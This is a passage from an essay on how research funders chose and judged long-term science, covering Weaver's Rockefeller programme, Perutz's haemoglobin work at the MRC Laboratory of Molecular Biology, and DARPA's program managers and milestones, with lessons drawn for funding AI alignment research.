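Choosing grantees themselves took the officers far more work than handing decisions to a committee, because they needed reliable contacts in eight disciplines. It also let them support work that specialists might have turned down. Few of the grantees in biochemistry and biophysics were biochemists in the usual sense, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent. Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work in biochemistry, and a committee of leading biochemists would probably have disagreed. Kohler observes that the large government funders that came later used peer review, which limited their managers' discretion, although DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave its program managers a good deal of it.

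Weaver did not supervise research in detail, so grant holders had to get most of their technical criticism from each other. In 1935 Tisdale reported on a project in Utrecht that had brought the microbiologist Albert Kluyver together with the physicist Leonard Ornstein. The biologists had at first been lost in Ornstein's laboratory. Kluyver had thought he knew something about experimental accuracy, but Ornstein's constant checking of the light sources showed him he had more to learn. Weaver could not have taught Kluyver this from New York, but his preference for teams that mixed disciplines made it more likely that someone would.

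### The 1934 review

By late 1933 the trustees were worried about money and the state of the country. One thought the Foundation should spend much of its income on studying crime, because civilization might not last long enough to benefit from research. The trustees appointed Fosdick to lead a review of the whole Foundation. Fosdick chose Simon Flexner to head the group of scientists who would examine Weaver's programme. Flexner was the director of the Rockefeller Institute, a separate medical research centre whose department heads were completely free to choose problems. Kohler suggests that Fosdick may have picked him because he was known to be unsympathetic.

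Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, told the review that the Foundation should not interfere with individual genius. He wanted less planning and "more scientific opportunism". William Howell, a retired physiologist, also feared for the independence of science, but he did not want the Foundation to follow scientific fashion. He suggested that it set some long-range goals and endow a few strong institutions to pursue them.

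Flexner raised the most detailed objections. He argued that a plan backed by so much money would close off some areas of research and tempt scientists into others because they wanted grants. He thought it odd that mathematicians and physicists should have so much influence over biology and medicine. He also denied that Weaver had a programme at all, since physical and chemical methods were general tools. He thought some projects had been designed less because they were feasible than because they "fitted into the foundation scheme".

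Fosdick wrote privately that he had got very little from these reports. He considered the argument over planning an old one that the Foundation had settled in 1928. In his official report, though, he conceded much of Flexner's point. If a foundation announces an interest in a subject, he wrote, "there will be plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it, and even well-meaning trustees may choose badly. He offered critical judgement, common sense and constant vigilance as safeguards, but did not explain how anyone would notice if these had failed.

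The review gave Weaver more control. To save money, the trustees abolished the grants that universities could spend as they liked and reduced fellowships outside the chosen fields. They also told the officers to make as much use as possible of small grants for individual projects that fitted their programmes.

### Psychobiology

Fosdick took one criticism more seriously. Until about 1935 Weaver's programme was closely tied to "psychobiology", a joint effort with Alan Gregg, director of the Foundation's medical sciences division. It covered psychiatry, the nervous system, hormones and the biology of sex. Weaver presented it fervently to the trustees in February 1934. He asked whether scientists could cure glandular disorders, make human behaviour rational, and learn enough genetics to "breed, in the future, superior men".

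David Edsall, a trustee and the dean of Harvard Medical School, had consistently supported Weaver but found these claims too optimistic. After consulting colleagues, he told Fosdick that there was no dependable evidence that large efforts would produce rapid results. He expected decades of painstaking work. Chemists had recently isolated the sex hormones, drug companies were rushing to sell them, and claims of miraculous cures were widespread. By the middle of the decade, a backlash had begun.

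Weaver gradually moved his own grants towards biochemistry, and in 1937 Fosdick, by then president, transferred hormones, nutrition and sex biology to Gregg's division. Kohler reports that Weaver was rather relieved, because these subjects had lost their fashionable appeal. His support for them ended through the reorganization rather than because the work had failed a test, so he did not have to decide whether to stop it when there were no agreed grounds for deciding.

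But psychobiology had been useful to Weaver, because as long as he and Gregg worked as one unit, he could support biochemistry and genetics as preparation for a science of human behaviour. Kohler doubts that the trustees of 1933 would have paid for basic physical science on its own merits. Still, it is risky for managers to justify basic research by promising progress on a more ambitious goal. Weaver's extravagant promises had already led Fosdick to warn him, in March 1934, against excessive zeal and "bizarre" projects.

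### Which fields were ready

Weaver explained his choices most clearly in reports and letters from 1936 to 1938, when he compared whole fields. He considered how good the science was and what the Foundation's money would add.

Experimental embryology was a small, healthy field. He expected chemical and X-ray studies of developing embryos to lead to important advances, but not for some time, so he kept his support small. Nutrition mattered much more to the public. It was also growing fast on money from government agencies and drug companies, and he limited himself to the biochemistry of vitamins.

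Weaver wanted to bring physics into biology, but he called biophysics "an orphan subject". It had no university departments and no agreed core of problems, and able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they had little chance of a permanent job. A funder would have had to endow professorships, build laboratories and train recruits before seeing much in return, which the Foundation was unwilling to do in 1938. Weaver instead recommended biophysics to a new foundation, as a subject for people with faith and patience.

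Weaver put most of his effort into genetics, cell physiology and, above all, biochemistry. These fields already had clear problems, good laboratories and a supply of young researchers, as well as large areas that nobody had yet explored with the new techniques. In Kohler's summary, the ideal field had some success behind it and obvious potential. It could show results without a huge investment, and more money would still make a significant difference.

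Weaver therefore funded molecular biology before it existed by building on established fields. His reasoning about biophysics may be the most useful part for a funder of alignment research, since a shortage of good applicants can mean that a subject offers no careers rather than that it lacks good problems. However, his criteria favoured quick results, so a subject that badly needed a patient funder would have scored poorly, as biophysics did.

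Weaver applied similar reasoning when he ended the programme. By the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale, and according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver himself planned the Foundation's move into agricultural research.

### Weaver's own measure of success

In a 1936 report on what the grants had achieved, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the money had increased the amount of research in the chosen fields without changing its nature or quality. He looked for success in investigations and changes of interest "which would not have occurred if this program had not been followed". He wrote that even these were still more potential than actual. His best examples included the chemist Linus Pauling's work, the isotope research of Bohr, Krogh and Hevesy, and William Astbury's use of X-rays to study the structure of proteins.

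This is a much better standard than counting papers, since a funder can always buy more papers, but it is very hard to apply. Nobody could observe what Pauling would have done without the grant, and Weaver, who made the estimate, had every reason to want a favourable answer. He deserves some credit for reporting that much of his spending had failed his own test.

Weaver and Flexner both expected grants to draw scientists towards problems they would not otherwise have worked on. Flexner thought this did harm because scientists knew best what to work on, while Weaver thought it was the purpose of the programme. A funder who agrees with Flexner should probably choose good people and let them pick their own problems, but one who agrees with Weaver needs a reason to think scientists are overlooking something. Weaver's reason was that biologists stayed within their disciplines and made too little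 use of the new instruments.

### How much credit Weaver deserves

The programme's admirers make large claims for it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* credits the Foundation with rooting the new science "almost singlehandedly". An online essay, *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, points out that 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes awarded for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people the Foundation had funded, on average more than 19 years before they won.

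The long interval is good evidence that Weaver was not just backing people who were about to win prizes. But the figure of 15 out of 18 is weaker evidence of his judgment than it seems. Private foundations, including Rockefeller, were the main source of money for biological research until the Second World War, so a gifted scientist working on these questions in the 1930s had a good chance of receiving Rockefeller money whoever ran the division. The count also leaves out grantees who never won a prize.

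The historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked the usual account in 1982. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) describes her argument and the dispute that followed. Abir-Am held that Weaver's policy amounted to moving technology from physics and chemistry into biology. She called this a "colonization" of biology by physics, designed to produce rapid progress. The Foundation was one of the steadiest funders of biology between 1930 and 1960, but that does not mean it created the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. In her view, the Foundation sped up the study of life at the molecular level, but its contribution to the new discipline was more apparent than real.

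The historians John Fuerst, Ditta Bartels, Robert Olby and Edward Yoxen published replies in 1984. Fuerst argued that physics had given biology techniques and had also defined the problems that molecular biologists would study. Yoxen had already argued that the Foundation organized its grants around problems to change what counted as an explanation in biology. If they were right, Weaver influenced the content of the science as well as its equipment.

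Abir-Am answered that Fuerst and Yoxen had mistaken the Foundation's philosophy for its policy. Its officers may have believed that physics would eventually explain life, but in practice they invested in the transfer of techniques. She also warned against explaining the rise of a whole science by one funder's decisions. A letter Weaver wrote after 1954 gives her some support. The National Library of Medicine describes it as expressing his doubt that the reductionism of modern physics, its habit of explaining things by their smallest parts, suited biology. But he may have thought differently 20 years earlier.

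Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, was still unconvinced by her claim that the physicists' instruments had come without biological ways of thinking, but his own history weakens the popular story. He separates the broad molecular biology of the 1930s, which centred on the structure of large molecules, from the narrower subject that developed around DNA in the 1950s. Most founders of the later subject were not trained as physicists, and it drew as much on genetics and the study of viruses as on physical instruments. The earlier researchers were also wrong about the central fact, since they thought genes were made of protein.

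A funder who backed the best theory of the gene in 1935 would therefore probably have backed a false one. Weaver's rule partly protected him, because the instruments worked whichever theory was true. Astbury believed in protein genes, but his laboratory also took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA.

The most important early evidence that genes are made of DNA came from outside the Foundation's program. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA could pass an inherited trait from dead bacteria to living ones. They worked at the Rockefeller Institute, which Flexner had run on the principle of leaving good scientists alone. Their discovery supports Flexner's side of the 1934 argument, though one case can't settle it.

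The dates also suggest that the Foundation's part was modest. *Institutionalizing molecular biology in post-war Europe*, a comparative study of the field's first institutes in four countries, says that molecular biology "acquired a social reality only around 1960". Rheinberger, who credits Weaver with a vital role in setting the stage, places the main discoveries in the 1950s and early 1960s. Weaver's influence is easiest to see in biochemistry, where Kohler describes a new generation emerging in the late 1930s. Many of them came from the Rockefeller programme, and they could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge as well as organic chemistry. It is reasonable to credit Weaver with helping to train and equip people who later built the field, but not with foreseeing what they would find.

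García Deister's own example supports this reading. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how bacteria switch a group of genes on and off. Jacob had been studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, and Monod, on a different floor of the same building, had been studying how bacteria digest sugar. They recognised gene regulation as a problem only in the late 1950s, when they noticed that their results resembled each other. The Foundation had helped by supplying Monod's department with equipment. Gene regulation was not among the problems in the plan Pauling sent the Foundation in 1945, which proposed to solve the central problems of biology over 15 years at a cost of $6 million. Yet historians often present Jacob and Monod's explanation as the solution to one of the great problems that the Foundation had set out to solve.

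## The Laboratory of Molecular Biology: backing people through years without results

Max Perutz, one of the scientists the Rockefeller Foundation supported, began studying haemoglobin in Cambridge in 1937. He got his first rough picture of the molecule 22 years later, and for most of that time he had no method that could have produced one. His backers kept paying him anyway. In 1947 the Medical Research Council (MRC), the British government's funder of medical research, set up a small unit for his work. The unit grew into the Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB), whose scientists have won more Nobel Prizes than many countries have.

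In *The Medical Research Council Laboratory of molecular biology* (1997), Perutz recalled why he chose to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Scientists had just discovered that the enzymes driving chemical reactions in living cells are proteins, and believed that genes were proteins too, but knew almost nothing about the structure of any protein. Protein structure therefore seemed to him the central problem of biology. X-ray crystallography was the only method that could solve it even in principle, and haemoglobin was easy to get and formed good crystals.

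### A method that could not yet solve a protein

When X-rays pass through a crystal, its atoms scatter them into a pattern of spots on photographic film. To work out where the atoms are from these spots, a crystallographer needs to know the strength of the waves at each spot and their phase, which is where they were in the cycle from one peak to the next. The film records only the strength. Crystallographers could usually make up for the missing phases by informed guesswork if a molecule had a few dozen atoms, but haemoglobin has about 10,000. Perutz took superb photographs and showed them to anyone who would look, but according to the Nobel Prize's *Cracking the phase problem*, he changed the subject when people asked what the photographs meant.

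For years he tried to get round the problem with a Patterson map, which plots the distances between atoms from the strengths alone. It took hundreds of calculations for each spot and still left a lot of room for argument about where the atoms were.

John Kendrew joined Perutz in 1945. In his Nobel lecture, *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins* (1962), he said he was lucky to have known almost nothing about crystallography, because it meant he didn't see how far the method fell short. According to the biographical entry *Perutz, Max Ferdinand*, most professional crystallographers thought the project was hopeless, including the man who formally supervised Kendrew's doctorate.

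### What the backers had to go on

Perutz's money ran out in 1938, after Hitler annexed Austria. Lawrence Bragg, a founder of X-ray crystallography, had just taken over Cambridge's physics department, the Cavendish Laboratory, where Perutz worked. Bragg got him a Rockefeller grant, which fit Weaver's rule of backing physical techniques in biology.

Perutz soon found that haemoglobin was roughly spherical, that it consisted of two identical halves, and that its atoms had a definite arrangement. Many scientists at the time still regarded proteins as shapeless. These were real discoveries about a little-understood molecule, but they brought him no closer to determining the phases.

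He also had a mistaken reason for optimism. Crystallographers commonly assumed that proteins were made of regularly arranged small units, so the structure of one would provide decisive clues to all the others. The biographical entry suggests that without this belief, researchers might have been too discouraged to start. That is little comfort to a funder, since false beliefs also keep hopeless projects going.

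After the war the Rockefeller Foundation decided that Cambridge should pay Perutz's salary, but Cambridge was slow to do so. The biologist David Keilin, who had lent Perutz and Kendrew bench space, suggested that Bragg approach Edward Mellanby, the head of the MRC. Wellems (2010) recounts in *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball* that Mellanby agreed to pay even though Bragg told him that the work was difficult, the chances of success were remote, and even a success might be of no practical use to medicine for a long time.

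Bragg's pitch was unusually honest. It promised no result by a set date, so Mellanby had to rely on the importance of the question and the word of people whose judgment he trusted. Bragg later described similar reasoning of his own in a talk at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, saying that success had seemed almost impossible but the prize was "a dazzling one". This is a respectable argument for a small bet, but it would also justify many other small bets on important questions, so Bragg's confidence in Perutz was probably a large part of the reason for choosing this one.

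The outlook did not improve quickly. At a conference in 1948, Perutz said that analysing a protein crystal looked "about as promising as a journey to the moon". He added that several approaches had failed but many were still open. The data he and Kendrew reported there would have discouraged most scientists, according to *Wandering about allostery*, a later article on haemoglobin research.

### What a milestone review would have found in 1950

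If the MRC had reviewed the unit in 1950 and asked for the structure of one protein, a strict panel would have closed the project. Perutz had been working on haemoglobin for 13 years, with interruptions for internment and war work, and still did not have its structure. The unit did not yet have its other famous results to show either. The MRC LMB's timeline, *History of the LMB*, dates the double helix of DNA and the sliding-filament model of muscle to 1953.

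A more lenient panel might have counted the model of haemoglobin that Perutz published in 1949 as progress towards the milestone, which would have been almost as bad. The model, a stack of parallel chains inside a shape like a hat box, was wrong.

Francis Crick, a research student in the unit, said so most forcefully. In July 1951 Perutz presented his structure to the country's leading protein researchers, and Crick then gave a talk explaining why it could not be right and why their whole method had no chance of success. Bragg was furious and threatened to throw him out. Perutz took it better, and later admitted that he had suspected as much but "could not face the stark truth" about his years of work.

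Crick also said that one method, isomorphous replacement, might work. A chemist attaches a heavy atom, such as mercury, to the same place in every molecule of the crystal without disturbing the rest. The heavy atom changes the strength of the spots. A crystallographer can compare the patterns with and without it to locate the heavy atom, then use it as a reference point for calculating the phases. J. M. Robertson in Glasgow had already used the method on small molecules.

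So a panel that understood the physics could have usefully concluded in 1950 that Perutz should keep working on the same problem with a different method. To get there, it would have needed to ask how he intended to get the phases instead of how close he was to a structure. But it might also have dismissed the right method, because experts could reasonably have objected that one heavy atom would make no visible difference among thousands of light ones.

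### The heavy atom and the first structure

Perutz had measured, for another purpose, how strongly a haemoglobin crystal scatters X-rays. He found that the waves from the light atoms mostly cancel out, so a heavy atom should show up after all. In 1953 he received a paper by Austin Riggs at Harvard, who was studying sickle cell anaemia and had found that haemoglobin with mercury attached still carried oxygen normally. This suggested that the mercury left the structure intact. Perutz made crystals with mercury, photographed them, and saw the spots in the same positions as before, but with slightly different strengths.

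Perutz and Crick never quite agreed on how much the 1951 talk had helped. Crick remembered calculating that the method should work, with luck. Perutz said that Crick might have mentioned it but had given no reason to expect a measurable effect. Either way, the talk made it much harder for Perutz to go on with the Patterson maps.

The mercury photographs gave the backers their first good evidence that a solution was within reach. Perutz thought he would have the structure within a year. It took six years, because he needed several different heavy atoms and a great deal of computing.

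Kendrew was the first to solve a protein's structure, that of myoglobin, a muscle protein about a quarter the size of haemoglobin. He and his colleagues tried several hundred chemicals to find two or three that put a heavy atom in the right place. The full X-ray pattern had about 25,000 spots, more than any computer of 1955 could handle, and the method was unproven in three dimensions, so he divided the work into stages. About 400 spots from the centre of the pattern would give a blurred picture at a resolution of 6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), enough to separate one stretch of the protein chain from another. Nearly 10,000 spots would separate groups of atoms, and all 25,000 would just about separate single atoms.

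Kendrew finished the first stage in 1957. The map showed a chain wandering irregularly through the molecule and a dense flat disk where the iron was. As he had expected, it could not show how the chain was coiled or any of its side groups. The second stage, in 1959, showed both. By then Allen Edmundson, a student at the Rockefeller Institute, was working out the order of myoglobin's amino acids by chemistry alone. Comparing the two sets of results confirmed many identifications and corrected mistakes in each.

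Kendrew's stages were good milestones. Each involved a definite amount of work and came with a prediction of what the picture would show, and a failure at 6 ångströms would have saved measuring thousands more spots. But nobody could have planned them in 1947, because they depended on a method that Perutz had yet to make work. An alignment team with no method for its main problem is in a similar position, and adding dates to its plan will not change that. Perutz, like Kelly's group at Bell Labs, at least knew what a solution would look like.

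The MRC's spending followed the evidence more closely than the story of patient support suggests. Before the main results came, it paid for a few scientists, who worked in whatever space they could find. By 1956 Perutz was looking for room in a butterfly museum and thinking of asking for a proper laboratory, but he knew the case was weak because nobody had solved the structure of a protein and Crick and Watson's account of how DNA copies itself was unproved. In 1957 the myoglobin map appeared, and experiments at other laboratories confirmed the DNA proposal. Fred Sanger, who had worked out the sequence of insulin, agreed to join. When Perutz presented his plans, the Council approved them the same day. The new building opened in 1962.

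Perutz gave much of the credit to Harold Himsworth, who ran the MRC from 1949 to 1968 and supported the unit when it had few results. Perutz reported to him without a committee in between. This let one well-informed person keep supporting an unfashionable project, though it would have protected a bad project just as well.

### How Perutz ran the laboratory

When the new laboratory opened, Perutz persuaded the MRC to make him chairman of a governing board instead of director. The other members were Crick, Kendrew and Sanger. The board kept major decisions of scientific policy for itself and left Perutz to carry them out, but it met only rarely. According to Perutz, it never directed anyone's research. It tried to attract or keep talented young people and "gave them a free hand". (The title had another advantage. MRC directors had to leave their laboratories at retirement age, and as Blow (2002)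 tells it in *Max Ferdinand Perutz 1914–2002*, Perutz announced that he had never been one and carried on working.)

Perutz spent his time at the bench and thought this set a good example. He saw his job as taking an interest in people's research and making sure they had the means to do it, so he paid close attention to equipment. Early on, he and Kendrew had got the MRC to pay for an engineer, who designed an X-ray tube with a beam ten times stronger than any they could buy. The new laboratory therefore had large mechanical and electronic workshops, its own stores, and an engineer to repair instruments, so people did not have to wait for outside firms.

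Scientists had to share instruments, which saved money and made them talk to each other. Perutz believed that laboratories often fail because their scientists never talk to each other, so he built a canteen for morning coffee, lunch and tea, which his wife Gisela ran for more than 20 years. His office door opened straight onto the corridor, so anyone could walk in.

These arrangements encouraged conversation, but people can talk every day without hearing that their work is going wrong. Laboratory seminars often draw only the speaker's own group, so Crick started an annual week of seminars, known as Crick Week, that everyone attended. He asked searching questions and made sharp comments. Crick had nearly lost his place for criticizing Perutz this way in 1951, but Crick Week made such criticism an ordinary part of the year.

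The practice takes few resources and is probably the easiest one to copy. A group without a benchmark can still ask people outside each project to look for its flaws. But the week depended a lot on Crick, and Perutz called it a sad day when Crick left for California. Small groups may also have helped. When Connor (2002) visited for *Inside the Nobel Prize factory*, most groups had three to five researchers, and the deputy director, Hugh Pelham, said that large groups tend to think along one line and miss the alternatives.

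In the unit's early days, researchers mostly decided for themselves when to stop a project. Kendrew began by comparing haemoglobin from adult and foetal sheep, a project Perutz later called grossly premature, and then switched to myoglobin. The laboratory also tolerated long periods without results, such as Sanger's many fallow years between the work that won his first Nobel Prize and the work that won his second.

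### Reviews every five years

The MRC later reviewed its laboratories formally every five years, and its *Summary of MRC Unit and Institute Quinquennial Reviews* (2012) describes the procedure. About a year before the laboratory's funding ends, the director submits a report on the past five years and plans for the next five. Referees in Britain and abroad comment on it. A panel that includes independent experts meets in London, then spends two days at the laboratory questioning the director and the programme leaders. The panel scores each programme of work and gives some feedback before it leaves. A full report follows, usually within four weeks, and the director can respond before the MRC decides on the budget.

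Gebel, Velu and Vidal-Puig (2024) report in the *Nature* article *The strategy behind one of the most successful labs in the world* that LMB reviewers score each group on its past work and, with more weight, on its prospects. They say a group that scores below a threshold closes within a year. The MRC doesn't mention a threshold in its summary, but it does ask the panel to say whether a laboratory's work should continue and on what scale.

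The weight given to prospects means that a group with a promising new method has a chance even after five poor years, while a group relying on an old success is at risk. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024) describes the practice as "fail fast", although five years is long compared with most grants.

It is hard to say whether Perutz would have survived a review five years after the unit was founded. By then, in 1952, Crick had discredited the old method and nobody had yet tried mercury. Reviewers would have had to score Perutz on a technique that many experts thought could not work on a protein. He might well have scored low, though a panel that looked at the whole unit could have noticed how able its recruits were.

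A later project gives some reason for optimism. Richard Henderson shared a Nobel Prize in 2017 for work, begun in the 1970s, on using electron microscopes to see the structure of proteins. Pelham, by then director, wrote in FEBS Network's *The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB)* that even ten years earlier the chances of success had seemed remote. Reviewers must have let the work continue while success still looked unlikely. But Henderson ran the laboratory from 1996 to 2006, so his experience may be weak evidence of how a junior group leader would have fared.

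Some scientists at the laboratory disliked being reviewed. Aaron Klug, a former director, complained to Connor that funders wanted to know which hypothesis he was testing when he was often just exploring: "You practically have to tell them what you are going to discover." Any review that scores prospects will invite this complaint, because it requires a forecast. Pelham was more accepting, since he admired the long view but thought there also had to be achievement over shorter periods.

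Gerry Rubin, who led a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in the United States, said the campus based its review cycle largely on laboratories like the LMB, according to MRC LMB's *A roll of the dice*. The LMB has since changed the interval between its own reviews. According to the MRC LMB website, an outside committee now reviews tenured group leaders every seven years, and new group leaders have six years before a decision on tenure.

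### Haphazard growth or a strategy

In the late 1950s a Soviet delegation came to Cambridge to find out how Perutz had planned his unit. He wrote that they imagined he had picked his team as Noah picked the animals, with two mathematicians, two physicists, two chemists and so on. They were disappointed to hear that the team had grown haphazardly and that he let people do whatever interested them.

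Gebel and colleagues argue instead that the laboratory's organisation makes discoveries more likely. They interviewed 12 senior scientists from inside and outside the laboratory and read 60 years of its archives, including outside assessments and records of management meetings. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Cambridge collaboration spurs breakthroughs* (2024) quotes them as writing, "None of these discoveries was serendipitous." The study had begun at the school a decade earlier as a student paper.

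Their main finding is a loop between scientific questions and new instruments. A hard question leads someone to build a better tool, other groups adopt it, and what they see with it suggests new questions. Managers encourage this loop through funding. According to IfM's *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*, groups decide how to use their own scientific resources, while an executive committee pays for major technology. Equipment that several groups request gets priority. The laboratory also judges a team partly by whether colleagues elsewhere in the building adopt its tools.

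Adoption by colleagues is an attractive proxy for success in a field with no benchmark, because people seldom waste time on a tool that doesn't work for them. But everyone in a building can adopt the same mistaken method. Protein crystallographers in several laboratories were using Patterson maps in the 1940s.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Perutz described how he came by his researchers and their research problems, while Gebel and colleagues mostly described how the laboratory treated people once they were there. Perutz left some aspects of the research to chance, but he carefully planned the workshops, the canteen and the shared instruments.

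The archives and interviews can support the claim that these practices existed and that managers thought they mattered. The loop can also be seen in particular cases. The stronger X-ray tube helped to solve the first protein structures. Later, a team spent years using X-rays to find the structure of a bacterial ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in a cell. A member of that team then solved the structure of a mammalian ribosome with the improved electron microscopes, using a day of data collection and a few weeks of computing.

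The claim that no discovery was serendipitous goes too far. Perutz counted Bragg's arrival at the Cavendish as a stroke of luck, and Riggs was studying a blood disease when he found that haemoglobin tolerates mercury. As with Bell Labs, one laboratory's record cannot show how much of its success came from its management. Nor can it show whether Perutz was right that some of the laboratory's best work could never have survived on short-term grants. Studies that compare long grants with short ones are a better test of that claim.

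## DARPA: program managers, milestones and the right to stop

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. It has no laboratories, so it pays companies, universities and other outside organizations to do the work. About 100 program managers make most of the decisions. Each is a technical expert who joins for four or five years, designs a research program, picks the teams and can move money between them. Like Himsworth at the MRC, a program manager can back an unfashionable idea without a committee's approval. But a program lasts only a few years, and the manager normally must say at the start what the teams should achieve and by when.

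### From an idea to a program

Joshua Elliott, a physicist by training, was a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, he explains that the biggest part of interviewing for the job is pitching a program. About nine times out of ten, the new manager ends up running a modified version of that program or a different one. DARPA traditionally looked for big ideas, drive and an ability to communicate, and gave little thought to management experience.

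A program manager often tries out an idea with a small study, called a "seedling", before asking for a full program. Cheney and Van Atta describe one from the early 2000s in *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs*. Gunnar Carlsson, a mathematician at Stanford, thought that topology, the study of shape, could help find patterns in very large data sets. A program manager heard him lecture and got him seedling money. Carlsson's group found patterns that existing methods had missed, and the next manager used these results to win approval for a program lasting several years.

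To get that approval, a manager has to persuade an office head and then the DARPA director. This is the only official checkpoint before a program starts, according to Benjamin Reinhardt, whose 2020 essay on the agency is the subject of Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020). The manager then publishes a call for proposals and chooses the teams, and the office head signs off on the choice. In Elliott's program on AI that could coach small groups of people, some teams built the AI, others studied group psychology, and a single team built the test environment, designed the experiments and ran the evaluations.

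Program managers follow their teams closely once work starts. Elliott held meetings every six months, some with as many as 200 people, and working groups spoke by phone five times a week. He also visited teams and spent a whole day going through each one's work in detail. A DARPA team hears within weeks if its manager is unhappy, whereas a team at the LMB might wait five years for a formal verdict. A DARPA team's funding may also depend on milestones, which are results due by a set date. If a team falls behind, the manager can quickly move money to one that is doing better. The managers themselves usually face a review once a year.

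This is the standard version, and Cheney and Van Atta found many departures from it in their nine cases. For example, directors thought of some programs themselves and hired managers to run them. The sample probably makes DARPA look better than it is, because the agency publicizes its successes more than its failures, and most of the cases rely on a single interview.

### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote a list of questions that managers still have to answer about a proposed program:

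- What are you trying to do, in words that anyone can follow?
- How do people do it now, and where do they fall short?
- What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
- Who would benefit, and how much difference would success make?
- What risks does the work carry?
- How much money does it need?
- When will it be finished?
- What tests, midway and at the end, would show whether it had worked?

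Answering the last question requires a success criterion, which alignment researchers often lack. At DARPA, only the director and the program manager have to agree on a test for their program, and the director can withhold the money until they do. Perutz could easily have named such a test in 1947, but he had no good reason to expect his method to pass it.

### A vague goal and a yearly test

Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, wanted DARPA to build computer systems that could reason, learn from experience, take advice, explain themselves and respond intelligently to new situations. No single test covers all of these abilities. He hired Ron Brachman, an AI researcher, to turn this goal into a program, which became the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL).

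Brachman consulted other researchers and held a workshop. They settled on a virtual office assistant that would find information and schedule meetings. Building it would bring together separate lines of AI research such as language, planning and learning. A team led by the research institute SRI International submitted a 20-page proposal for a project called CALO. Tether rejected it and told the team to concentrate on learning in every part of the system. The same team then changed its focus and its measures of progress.

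The new focus let evaluators test the assistant with and without what it had learned from its users, and treat the difference as the measure of progress. Cheney and Van Atta call this a legitimate approach but not the only one. The comparison also produced clear graphs, which helped to sell the program when Congress threatened to cancel it.

*Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, an article on CALO's time-management software, describes the yearly test. An independent evaluator wrote about 60 question templates on time management and showed them to the developers in advance. One template asked the system to rank several possible meeting times. People then used CALO in their normal work for a week so that it could learn about them. Afterwards the evaluator picked a few templates (nine in the second year), filled in each with three sets of details, and scored both versions of CALO from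 0 to 4.

The evaluator scored each ranking with Kendall's tau (τ), a statistic that is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The score was 2(τ + 1). Suppose CALO ranked five meeting times correctly except for swapping two that were next to each other in the list. Nine of the ten pairs would be in the right order and one would not, so τ would be (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and the score 3.6. A random list would score 2 on average, so a score of 2.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how the version without learning scored.

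Some of these questions had no objectively correct answer. For example, an arbitrator decided the best time for a meeting by looking at everyone's calendars and preferences and asking questions if necessary. But the evaluator had written down the procedure before the test, and the developers could not choose the answer. Managers of alignment research could fairly easily do the same when a result depends on judgment, by deciding beforehand who will judge it and how.

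Carnegie Mellon University ran a second PAL project, RADAR, and tested it on members of the public. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) describes how volunteers stood in for an absent conference planner during a crisis that forced them to reschedule talks and change rooms. Some used ordinary office software, some a version of RADAR without learning, and some a version with learning. Only what RADAR had picked up through normal use counted as learning, so programmers could not raise the score by typing in facts.

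DARPA wanted the test to stay the same each year so that any improvement would be visible. Steinfeld and colleagues thought this was nearly impossible with such a complicated task. Developers could build the system around a crisis that never changed, but if it changed, one year's crisis might be easier than the last. Steinfeld's team varied the details within limits and included the group with ordinary software every time, so they could see whether the task itself had become harder. A year later, *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2007) reported that learning had improved overall performance.

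DARPA changed how it measured CALO as the program went on. The program had four phases, with an evaluation after each. DARPA tested separate components in the first year, and in the last evaluation it looked at whether the results had been put to use. Part of CALO went into a military command system. SRI also used the technology to develop Siri, which Apple later bought. A version for DARPA's own program managers worked but never got through the agency's certification process.

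Tether had therefore made a vague goal measurable, but only by choosing one part of it. The yearly scores were good evidence that the assistants learned, but much weaker evidence that learning was the right part to choose. Siri's later success does not settle that question, because the scores compared versions of the software and did not measure how much people wanted it. DARPA's speech evaluations had a wider effect because they gave a whole field a common test.

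### A program without milestones

Critics worry that milestones favour work that teams can demonstrate on a set date. One of Cheney and Van Atta's cases supports the critics. Around 1990 a program manager named Slusarczuk took over a program on high-definition displays. He had to show progress but had no formal reviews or specific milestones.

Reviewers from the army, navy and air force recommended three kinds of display, and each service tended to favour technology in which it already had a stake. They rejected a proposal from Texas Instruments for a chip that made pictures with tiny moving mirrors. Slusarczuk thought the chip was risky but had great potential. He consulted another program manager, who agreed, and then gave the company part of the money it needed. By the time Cheney and Van Atta wrote, 80% of cinemas and half of all electronic projectors used the technology.

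Slusarczuk relied on knowing the work well. He required everyone in the program to attend a yearly meeting to share results, and arranged private conversations between firms that had not noticed they could help each other. Any university group that received more than $250,000 had to send its lead scientist to a company in the program to learn about its problems. This grant condition got researchers to talk to engineers, which Bell Labs had done by putting them in the same organization.

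A less able manager with the same freedom could have wasted the whole budget, and Cheney and Van Atta would have been less likely to hear about it. DARPA has since put more emphasis on milestones. But if alignment funders require every project to produce a result by a certain month, teams will tend to propose what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, and conceptual research will look like a bad bet even when it is not.

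### How programs fail and how they end

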